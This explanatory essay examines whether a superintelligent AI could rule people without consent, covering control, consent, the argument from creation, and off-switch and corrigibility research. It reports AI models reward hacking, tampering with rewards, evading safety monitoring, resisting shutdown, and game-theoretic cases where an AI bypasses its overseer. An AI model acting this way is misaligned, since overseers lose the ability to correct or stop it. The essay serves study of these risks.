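# Could a superintelligent AI control people without their consent, and could human minds keep up with it?

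## What is being asked, and what do control and consent mean?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. AI safety and political philosophy both deal with the question of whether such a system could come to rule people, with or without their agreement, and people outside those fields argue about it too. In an everyday version of the argument, one person might say that a superintelligent AI could treat humans the way humans treat animals. Another might answer that the comparison fails because humans built AI, can switch it off and have minds without a fixed limit.

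The first speaker is relying on a point about intelligence and power. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, yet people keep lions in zoos, hunt them for sport and have pushed them towards extinction. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a layman's introduction from 2016, puts this down to intelligence alone. The second speaker's reply contains three claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

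- Humans made AI, whereas animals did not create humans. This helps only if having made AI gives humans lasting control over it.
- Humans can switch AI off. That depends on why a machine would let itself be switched off, on who holds the off-switch, and on whether they could use it in time.
- The human mind has no fixed limit. The physicist David Deutsch defends a version of this, in which people are "universal explainers", able to come to understand anything that can be understood. One test is whether there is anything a human mind could never understand. Another is whether human minds can keep pace with machines in practice, since a mind could be unlimited in principle and still too slow.

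The comparison with animals raises the question of consent, because humans control lions without their agreement. It matters whether ruling people requires their consent, since even a far more capable ruler might need it. It also matters whether people's agreement would count as consent, since it might be worth little if they could not understand what they were agreeing to.

### How people make and run AI models

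Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but developers of current AI models set up a process that finds the program for them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in the second International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Developers start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Numbers called weights record those strengths. During pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the result, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer.

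The finished model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. To run it, an operator loads the weights onto computers and gives the model an input, such as a question. Developers can also connect the model to a web browser, a memory and other tools to make an AI agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal. Nobody chose the weights one by one, and developers cannot fully predict how the model will behave. The weights are easy to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

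### Three kinds of control

Control is the ability to make outcomes follow one's choices even when another agent would choose differently. The last part matters most because an observer cannot tell from the outcome which of two parties is in control while both want the same thing. An AI that has always done what its operators wanted may be under their control, or it may so far have had no reason to do anything else.

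*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the result is not a foregone conclusion, as the sunrise is. The definition deliberately does not mention a second agent. The paper gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook, which shows that command over things does not guarantee getting what one needs. Humans can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts, people lose some of their ability to settle disputes, even though no machine has taken charge. Being ruled is narrower than losing control, because it requires that another agent's choices prevail.

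Saying that an AI makes choices or has goals implies nothing about whether it is conscious. Chin and colleagues describe AI systems the way they describe companies, which can be said to want higher profits without feeling anything.

Three kinds of control are easy to confuse. A party may set a system's starting conditions before it runs, steer the system while it runs, or hold a veto, which is the power to stop an action but not to direct what happens instead. A passenger who pulls a train's emergency cord can stop the train but can't send it to a different town. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), makes a similar division. It defines loss of control in terms of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Directing a model is steering it, modifying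 it changes its starting conditions, and shutting it down is a veto.

A company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download has only the first of the three kinds of control. It chose the training data, the training method and the behaviour to reward, but once strangers run copies on their own computers, it cannot steer or stop those copies. This is why Chin and colleagues insist that a party in control must be able to reset its goals as well as set them at the start.

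Steering also requires someone to notice what the system is doing, decide on a response, carry it out and then check again. A veto requires most of the same things. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who are supposed to intervene need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way of stopping the activity. A manager who approves decisions without being able to evaluate them lacks the first of these. An organisation may also keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards, so it could use its veto only by seriously disrupting those services.

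Chin and colleagues argue that a statement about control is incomplete until it specifies who has control and at what level, so it is not enough to say that "humans" have it. The operator of a data centre can cut the power to a model, but a person whose loan application the model rejected cannot. The statement "humans hold the off-switch" may therefore be true of only a few hundred people.

### What counts as consent

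Consent is voluntary, informed agreement that the person could have refused, and the refusal would have taken effect. It gives each person a veto over some of what others do to them. Medicine has developed the idea in most detail, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* shows that this veto is firm but limited. A patient may refuse an operation that every doctor recommends, but she cannot direct the hospital, for example by demanding the next available organ ahead of others on the waiting list.

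Agreement has to meet four conditions before it amounts to consent:

- It is voluntary. Coercion rules this out. For most philosophers that means threatening to leave a person much worse off than she is, or than she ought to be, if she says no.
- It is informed. The person need not know everything, and a volunteer in a drug trial can do without the history of the disease, but she does need to know the main risks. Lies about relevant matters defeat consent.
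- The person could have refused, and the refusal would have worked. When a competent adult Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, doctors may not give it, even to save the patient's life.
- The person can revoke it. Participants in medical research may withdraw at any point, and a patient who agreed several times and then changed her mind has not consented.

In medical ethics, consent also requires that the person be capable of making the decision, which excludes small children and people who are unconscious.

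A valid refusal requires less understanding than valid consent. Suppose a competent adult refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood the medical facts, and there is no time to correct him. Current practice still forbids doctors from restraining him and operating, although his consent might not have been valid if it had rested on the same misunderstanding. If the same holds for government, people who understand far less than a superintelligent AI could still refuse to be ruled by it, even if they could not validly authorise its rule.

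In this report, denying people consent means acting on them while ignoring their refusal or making it impossible. (In ordinary English, the person who "denies consent" is the one who refuses.) This can happen even if nobody objects. For example, a surgeon who tries an experimental procedure on an anaesthetised patient without having asked has denied that patient consent.

Bengio and colleagues define persuasion as using communication to change someone's beliefs without force or coercion, and they include emotional appeals as well as rational argument. Suppose a government wants to flood a valley for a reservoir. If the residents vote against the dam and the government floods the valley anyway, it acts without their consent. If it argues its case and the residents change their minds, it has their consent. If it wins the vote by hiding the engineers' report, it has manipulated them. Bengio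 and colleagues define manipulation as changing beliefs or behaviour without the person's full awareness or understanding. The government would have respected a refusal, but the residents could not make an informed choice. A very capable AI would have little need to override refusals if it could reliably prevent them, so it would matter a great deal how much of its influence was persuasion and how much was manipulation.

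### Superintelligence and the capability gap

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms such an intellect could take.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. In *On the potential of superfast minds*, Milan (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the fall to the carpet would seem to it to take hours.

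A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Companies and academic fields are weak versions that already exist, and a strong version might be a million copies of an expert-level AI dividing up a research programme. This form suits work that can be split into parts, but a larger group needs more coordination. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of a large retail chain, which reacts to someone stealing chewing gum no faster than the one employee who tries to stop the thief.

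A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, but it is not necessarily faster at the work humans can do. Bostrom compares this to the difference between humans and other animals. A dog would not learn to read a contract, even if it had a thousand years to try.

Someone who holds that the human mind has no fixed limit can consistently accept the speed and collective forms of superintelligence. But they have to deny that a superintelligence could differ from a human as a human differs from a dog, with some truths permanently out of human reach. Even if they are right, that does not settle who would be in control, because a contest over an off-switch may depend on who acts first. Bostrom thinks any of the forms could eventually produce the others, for instance if a very fast mind spent its extra time designing a better one. Hardware leaves plenty of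 room for speed. A modern transistor switches at least ten million times as fast as a neuron fires, according to *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction.

The capability gap is how far an AI exceeds the people overseeing it at the tasks that decide who prevails. The gap differs from task to task, and many tasks don't affect who prevails. A chess program that no human can beat can't use its skill at chess to stop someone from unplugging it. Skill at finding flaws in security software, or at hiding activity from a monitor, would matter much more.

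AI abilities are also uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues put it. In 2025 leading models performed at gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while a pop-up advertisement could derail an AI agent's entire task. In one study models answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture correctly and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. MIRI expects weaker AIs to keep having a mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and stronger ones to fall well outside the human range. While that mix persists, no single number can describe the gap between AI and human abilities, because an AI could be far better than its overseers at writing code but worse at judging whether the code is worth writing.

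Some of the gaps have narrowed quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At the time, most experts agreed that AI could not carry out projects lasting several days on its own or solve mathematics problems that need novel insight. At that pace of progress, a list of such limits can go out of date within months.

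## Does having made AI give humans lasting control over it?

The claim that humans control AI because they made it, as animals never made humans, can be written out in steps:

1. Humans made AI.
2. Whoever makes a thing decides what it does.
3. So humans control AI.

Few people dispute that humans made AI, so the argument for lasting control rests on the claim that a maker decides what its creation does, and continues to do so over time. An engineer might have full control of a machine on the day it leaves the workshop but have lost it a year later.

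Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) is a well-known statement of this view. Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes AI as mathematics and code running on computers, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". He argues that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, but AI is not alive, so it has no goals and will no more develop a mind of its own than a toaster will. As Guzman (2023) pointed out in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, he has money at stake because AI is central to many of the startups he invests in, though this does not affect whether his argument is sound.

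The people who build a thing are often not the ones who own, use or control it. A company that makes a toaster no longer owns it after selling it, and whoever has it at home decides when it runs. Andreessen also claims that AI is only code and wants nothing, but *Argument analysis of Andreessen's 'AI Will Save the World' article* argues that a system can act against human interests without wanting anything. A thermostat has no desires, yet it will heat an empty house if someone sets it wrongly. Andreessen also expects every child to have an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", which the critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, complains is hard to reconcile with calling AI mere code. A tutor that works towards a child's education for years is pursuing an aim in the sense that matters for control, whether or not it feels anything.

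Andreessen has since become more impressed by AI without becoming more worried about it. In 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI had reached artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level ability in all areas, about three months earlier, according to Hale's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (2026). In Andreessen and Rogan's *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), he still presents AI as an extension of people's thinking rather than a replacement for them. He also thinks that utopians and doomers both overestimate how fast change will come, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). But a machine with human-level general intelligence has little in common with a toaster, so his case for human control now has to depend more on the fact that people built it.

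### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The idea that a machine does only what its makers decide is older than electronic computers. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To warn readers against exaggerating its powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She was right about the Analytical Engine, because its operators would have had to work out every step and punch the instructions into cards, so a patient person could have followed the whole calculation on paper.

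One reading of Ada Lovelace's remark is that a machine can never surprise anyone. Alan Turing replied in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) that machines often surprised him. He thought people wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. For example, someone can know the rules of chess perfectly and still walk into a checkmate.

In his paper, Turing also proposed building a machine that would start out like a child and learn, partly from rewards and punishments. He wrote that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. This fairly describes the position of AI developers today.

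Ten years later the journal *Science* published an exchange on the same question. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He was concerned largely about speed, because a machine may finish acting before the people in charge have the information they need to intervene. He wrote that they had therefore better be sure the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

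Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, published a refutation a few months later. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction it outputs nothing that people did not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or are derived from them by rules the programmer supplied. Samuel thought this would be true even of a machine that rewrote its own rules or designed a better machine, because someone would first have to tell it how.

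Samuel had already written a program that could learn to play draughts better than he could. To compare possible moves, the program gave each board position a score:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f stood for a feature of the position, such as which side had more pieces, and each w was a number that set how much that feature counted. Samuel chose the features and the goal of winning, and the program adjusted the numbers as it played. In 1959 he reported that after only eight or ten hours of play, the program played better than he did.

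Samuel was right that nothing in this program came from magic and that he chose its aim. But Wiener was asking whether people could foresee and interrupt what a machine did, and tracing every move back to the programmer's instructions doesn't answer that. A bug in a payroll program also comes entirely from what the programmer typed, even though the programmer did not choose to underpay anyone.

### Other makers and what they made

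Human beings evolved by natural selection, in which genes that leave more copies of themselves become more common. This process gave people a sex drive and an attachment to their children, but no general wish to have as many descendants as possible. When effective contraception arrived, many people used it to have sex without having children. Some people who worry about AI take this as a warning that a process that favours one thing can produce a mind that pursues another.

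The comparison is flawed as an argument about makers because natural selection has no intentions, so a couple who use contraception are not disobeying anyone. AI developers can also, to some extent, look ahead, examine what they are building and change course halfway, which natural selection cannot do. The comparison supports the narrower point that selecting for a result doesn't guarantee an agent that aims at that result.

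Parents bring a child into the world, choose where it lives and goes to school, and for some years can make it go to bed. By the time the child is thirty, they may still have a lot of influence but very little control. The child can now earn a living, has the legal rights of an adult and no longer needs their permission for anything. The fact that they made the child hasn't changed, so their earlier control must have depended on the child's lack of independence rather than on having made it.

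Company founders vary more in how much control they keep. Steve Jobs co-founded Apple in 1976, lost a power struggle there in 1985 and left. Mark Zuckerberg has kept control of Meta, which he co-founded, because he holds shares that carry extra votes. Whether each man could be pushed out depended on his company's voting rules, not on his having helped create it.

A chess program that beats its author is a better example for the argument from creation. The author can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program does. But he can predict that it will play to win, and he can close or rewrite it whenever he likes. He controls its aim and whether it runs, but not its individual moves. This is safe in chess because the moves affect nothing outside the board. It would be riskier if each move were a bank transfer, because the author might not learn what a transfer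 was for until the money was gone.

### Why trained models fit the argument badly

Programmers write the rules that an ordinary program follows, but nobody writes the rules that a trained model follows. If a payroll program underpays an employee, a programmer can look for the line responsible, whereas a developer trying to find out why a model gave a false answer has only billions of weights to look at.

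The reward also doesn't fully determine what a model learns. Suppose developers reward a model whenever human raters approve of its answer. An honest model and a model that tells people what they want to hear give the same answers, and earn the same reward, on questions where the raters know the truth. But the flattering model earns more when the raters are mistaken. Training can therefore favor flattery even if the developers want honesty, because it rewards only the raters' approval.

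"Reward hacking" is when a model earns its reward without doing the intended work, for instance by altering the tests meant to check its code. This is hard to avoid in practice. Models are trained in environments where they attempt tasks and earn rewards. In an April review, the AI company Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the training environments it had in production for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfigurations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026).

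TechSpot reports that Anthropic also trained an experimental model on 80 environments with exploitable flaws. The model learned to attack simulated infrastructure, tamper with its own rewards and evade safety monitoring. The company intended to produce a badly behaved model, and its public models did not behave this way to the same degree. The experiment is therefore evidence that flawed rewards can lead to such behavior, but little evidence of how often they do.

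Models have also acted on real outside systems against their developers' intentions, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. The company blamed its own security practices, but it also found two faults in the models that nobody at Anthropic had put there on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) describes these faults as motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

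Samuel could rightly reply that everything still came from people, who chose the data and the rewards. That helps settle who is responsible, but it doesn't let developers know in advance what they have made. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*) that creators and users routinely discover abilities they didn't know about, even years after a large model is trained.

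### What AI developers can do that animals could not

Someone who accepts all this can still make a good argument from creation. Before releasing a system, its makers can study and change it in ways that lions never could with early humans and parents can't with their children. A company can run thousands of copies of a new model in invented situations, including ones where it would gain by misbehaving. It can stop a copy mid-task, restart it from the same point and change one detail to see what made the difference. It can also record the activity inside the network while the model works, and if it dislikes what it finds, it can retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

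Makers may not need to understand a system fully to use these advantages. People turned wolves into dogs over thousands of years, largely by keeping the tamer animals, while knowing almost nothing about how a dog's brain works. Anthropic's review of its training environments also counts in the makers' favour, because the company could look for flaws and found them.

But dog breeders could judge tameness by watching their dogs, since dogs don't pretend to be tame so that they'll be kept. A model that could distinguish a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Even without pretence, tests cover only the situations that testers think of. Retraining can also fail, because it changes behaviour through rewards. If raters couldn't recognise a false answer the first time, a second round with the same raters may teach the model to be more convincing.

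A reliable way to look inside a model would help with all of these problems. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour. The home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its interpretability team publishes, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

For years the most ambitious researchers hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, much as a programmer might reconstruct a finished program's source code. Two leading teams have moved away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was turning to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar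 shift at Anthropic, towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text were doing better, and Anthropic was already building monitors on them, but the team did not think they were reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Lindsey also expects a simpler method of oversight to become less effective. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch problems. This works less well when more of the thinking happens inside the network instead of in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6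 Sol.

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, are more hopeful. They found that most of the neurons they studied have one describable role, and that automatically written descriptions can be used to predict what neurons do. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters admires this work but points out that the leading companies keep their models' designs secret, so nobody outside those companies knows whether it would carry over to their models. Even with a list of what each neuron does, developers would not know how the whole network will behave in a situation nobody has tried.

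Developers in late 2026 therefore know far more about their models than lions knew about people, but far less than a programmer can find out about ordinary software. They can often catch bad behaviour and train it away, but they can't yet show that none is left. It is unclear whether their tools will improve faster than the models.

### Which kind of control comes from making something

Making a model gives people control over its starting conditions, and even that control is partial. They choose the training data and rewards, but have to find out afterwards what behaviour these produce.

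The power to steer or stop a model comes from having its weights and controlling the computers it runs on. A hospital that downloads a published model can instruct, retrain or shut down its copy, although it had no part in making the model. People can easily mistake the makers' power for a result of having made the model, because makers start out with both the weights and the computers.

A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself has an advantage over a parent or a founder, because it can keep correcting its mistakes after the model is in use. To do so, it has to notice them and still be able to change or stop the model. If AI systems come to design their successors, people will also be further removed from the starting conditions. Samuel would say that the chain of instructions still leads back to a person, but that person might have chosen very little of what the latest system does.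 People would then depend more on being able to stop the system, and a capable system with an aim of its own might have reasons to prevent them.

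## Why would a machine let itself be switched off?

In May 1951, Alan Turing gave a talk on BBC radio called "Can Digital Computers Think?", which survives as a transcript but not as a recording (Jones, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, 2004). Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept the upper hand, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said they ought to feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not promise that turning off the power would work, and in another talk from about that time he said that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

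Turning off the power works on a machine that can't prevent it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind. MuZero almost certainly has no information about its off-switch and no way to interfere with it, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. A more capable system might know about the switch and be able to disable it, copy itself to other servers or make threats. Whether that system stopped would depend partly on its goals.

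### Why a machine with a goal has a reason to keep running

In a 2008 conference talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. He argued that it would try to stop people from unplugging it, because an unplugged robot plays no more chess. The robot would resist even without a fear of death, as long as it had a goal and could work out that it can't reach that goal while it is off. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, summarized the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Thornley).

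Staying switched on is useful for so many purposes that an observer could expect a machine to value it without knowing what the machine is for. Philosophers call this "instrumental convergence", because agents with different goals converge on the same means, or instruments. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists resources, information and open options as other such means. Its argument assumes only that the agent has some goal and is at least minimally rational in pursuing it.

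In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) concedes that the argument that machines will resist being switched off fails for a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, though he thinks few real systems are like that. A more ordinary exception is a machine with a short task. If its only goal is to finish a report by five o'clock, it has no reason to resist being switched off at six.

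Russell concludes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of the off-switch and taken steps to protect itself. He compares planning to "just switch it off" to planning to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. The comparison assumes that the machine is far better than people at the contest over the switch, as AlphaGo is at Go.

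Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, objects that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that they don't need the instinct, because self-preservation follows from any objective people give them. But some critics deny that AI systems have objectives of this sort. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* contrasts AI with evolved animals, as Andreessen does, and argues that a well-designed AI has conditional goals that people control from outside.

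This is a fair description of a chatbot that answers a question and stops. It fits AI agents less well, because they are useful for their ability to keep pursuing a goal. LeCun's condition is also not entirely reassuring. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that some people might build in self-preservation on purpose, either because they would welcome machines replacing humanity or because they want a more human-like companion.

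Even if a machine does pursue goals, the argument shows only that it has a reason to resist shutdown, not how strong that reason is. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow found that agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards some choices but not certain to make them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that any goal that takes time to achieve gives a machine a reason to keep running, but concedes that this is "an incentive, not a prediction". A machine might also have several goals, and Thorstad notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that one of them could be respect for human preferences, which might outweigh the wish to finish a job. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that an agent that likes to keep its options open would not necessarily cause a catastrophe to do so.

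Thorstad reviews tests in which some leading language models interfered with their own shutdown, sometimes after being told to allow it. The researchers who ran the largest test concluded that such resistance may be hard to eliminate in some systems. Thorstad replies that nothing serious was at stake in that test and that clearer instructions later removed the behaviour.

### The off-switch game

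If a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to protect itself, designers could try giving it a less definite goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is.

The robot is considering a single action, such as booking a holiday for her. Let U be the value of that action to the human, which is positive if the holiday would suit her and negative if it wouldn't. She knows U, but the robot has only a set of probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

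- It can act without asking, which produces U.
- It can switch itself off, which produces 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and leaving the human free to stop it. If she lets it go ahead, the result is U, and if she switches the robot off, the result is 0.

Suppose the human never makes a mistake. She allows the action whenever U is positive and stops it whenever U is negative, so deferring always produces the larger of U and 0. The robot doesn't know U in advance, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)] to it, where E means the probability-weighted average over all possible values of U. A robot that decides alone has to choose between acting and switching off without knowing U, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0), the larger of the average value of acting and 0.

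Deferring is never worth less than deciding alone, because the human can choose the better result in each case, while the robot has to make one choice to cover all of them. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −20:

- Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

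The robot is 90% sure that the human would like the action, but it does better by its own standards if it leaves the off switch alone. The extra 2 comes from the one case in ten where the human would stop it from making a mistake.

This works only because her choice carries information about U. A power cut that struck at random half the time would stop good and bad actions alike, so waiting to see whether it came would be worth 3.5 instead of 7. The robot would therefore have a reason to protect its power supply from random cuts, such as those caused by lightning, but not from the human.

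### What happens when the human makes mistakes

People do make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She now allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth:

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

Acting alone is still worth 7, so deferring is better only if 9 − 11e is more than 7, which means e must be below 2/11, or about 18%. If the robot is 99% sure the action is good, the limit falls to about 2%. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20, and only the robot's confidence changes.

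| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Human error rate above which the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | about 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | about 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | about 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The more confident the machine is, the less human error it tolerates. This makes sense if the confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a machine can be confident and wrong, and that is when people most need the switch. The robot's calculation is the same whether or not its 99% confidence is accurate.

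The stakes matter as well as the robot's confidence. If the bad outcome were −200 instead of −20, a robot that was 99% sure would tolerate an error rate of about 17%. A machine that took disasters seriously enough could therefore stay correctable even when it thought them unlikely, but it would have to recognise that they were possible.

A robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that after a point, extra uncertainty gave the robot more reason to defer but reduced the value of what it did. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the robot can learn about the human's wishes only by letting her use the switch. If it had another way to find out, it might disable the switch, learn what she wanted and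 then decide whether to act.

The result depends on the robot's aim being the human's good. A robot that wanted something else would gain nothing from her judgement of what was good for her, and would treat her ability to switch it off as just a hazard. Developers who train a model with rewards can't yet ensure that it ends up with the aim they intended. The off-switch game is therefore better evidence about what they should try to build than about how existing systems will behave.

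### What changes in more realistic versions

The original analysis of human error assumed, for convenience, that the robot's beliefs followed a bell curve and that the human erred mostly when little was at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. For example, the human may be better at recognising bad actions than good ones, or the reverse.

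Whether the robot defers depends on the kind of mistakes its overseer makes. For the earlier robot that is 90% sure, acting alone is worth 7. Suppose a cautious overseer stops every bad action but also blocks a quarter of the good ones. Deferring to her is worth 0.75 × 9 = 6.75, so the robot bypasses her. A careless overseer approves every good action but lets through 90% of the bad ones. Deferring to him is worth 9 − 0.9 × 2 = 7.2, so the robot leaves him the switch, which he almost never uses. When a machine waits for approval, this may therefore reflect its overseer's habits more than its willingness to stop.

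In all these versions, the human knows exactly how good the action would be. A person overseeing a very capable machine would usually know less, and the machine might know things she didn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give both the human and the robot private information, and find that the robot may then bypass even a human who reasons perfectly.

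In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
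|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This plan is worth 1 on average over the four combinations of version and code. The two can do better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. When asked, the person then knows the code is new, and can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0 without risking a crash. This plan is worth 1.75 on average.

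The person prefers the second plan too, so the assistant has not betrayed her by acting alone. But an outside observer couldn't easily tell this assistant from one that skipped the question for its own purposes.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring to a human who knows everything it knows. They also prove that the assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. The second result is uncomfortable for anyone hoping to oversee a superintelligence, because a machine that already knew everything its overseers knew, including what they wanted, would learn nothing by asking them.

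Garber and colleagues show that giving people more information can make the assistant defer to them less. In a variant of the file example, the computer may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the person can see only the first digit, the best plan is for the assistant to ask her every time. When she can see the full version number, the best plan is for it to ask about one kind of code and run the other without asking. The pair then do better overall, but she can veto fewer actions. Letting the assistant send her short messages can also make it defer less, although if it could tell her everything it knows, it would have no need to bypass her.

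In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns a person's tastes from her choices, for example between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. She tries to pick what she likes but sometimes can't tell two similar options apart. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot facing such a person will defer only if it is uncertain about her tastes, though uncertainty alone is not enough. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that kept only a single best guess about her tastes never deferred. Its guess came from just 30 noisy choices, so it had good reason to be uncertain, but its design gave it no way to represent that uncertainty.

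Benavoli and colleagues also consider the case where each message burdens the human. A robot with no uncertainty then bypasses her even if she never makes a mistake, because asking has a downside and no benefit. They advise people who value the off-switch not to penalise a machine for asking. That advice may be hard to follow in practice, since the appeal of an AI agent is largely that it works without stopping to ask.

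### Making a machine indifferent to shutdown

Nate Soares and colleagues tried a different approach in "Corrigibility" (2015). A machine is corrigible if it lets its makers correct it. Thorstad lists the paper's four conditions for this. The machine tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

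The proposal was to adjust the machine's goals so that it would be indifferent to whether people shut it down. Suppose a machine gets 7 for carrying on and 0 for stopping. If a designer added a bonus of 7 for stopping when someone presses the button, the machine would get 7 either way and have no reason to interfere. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it would not need to trust human judgement or doubt its own.

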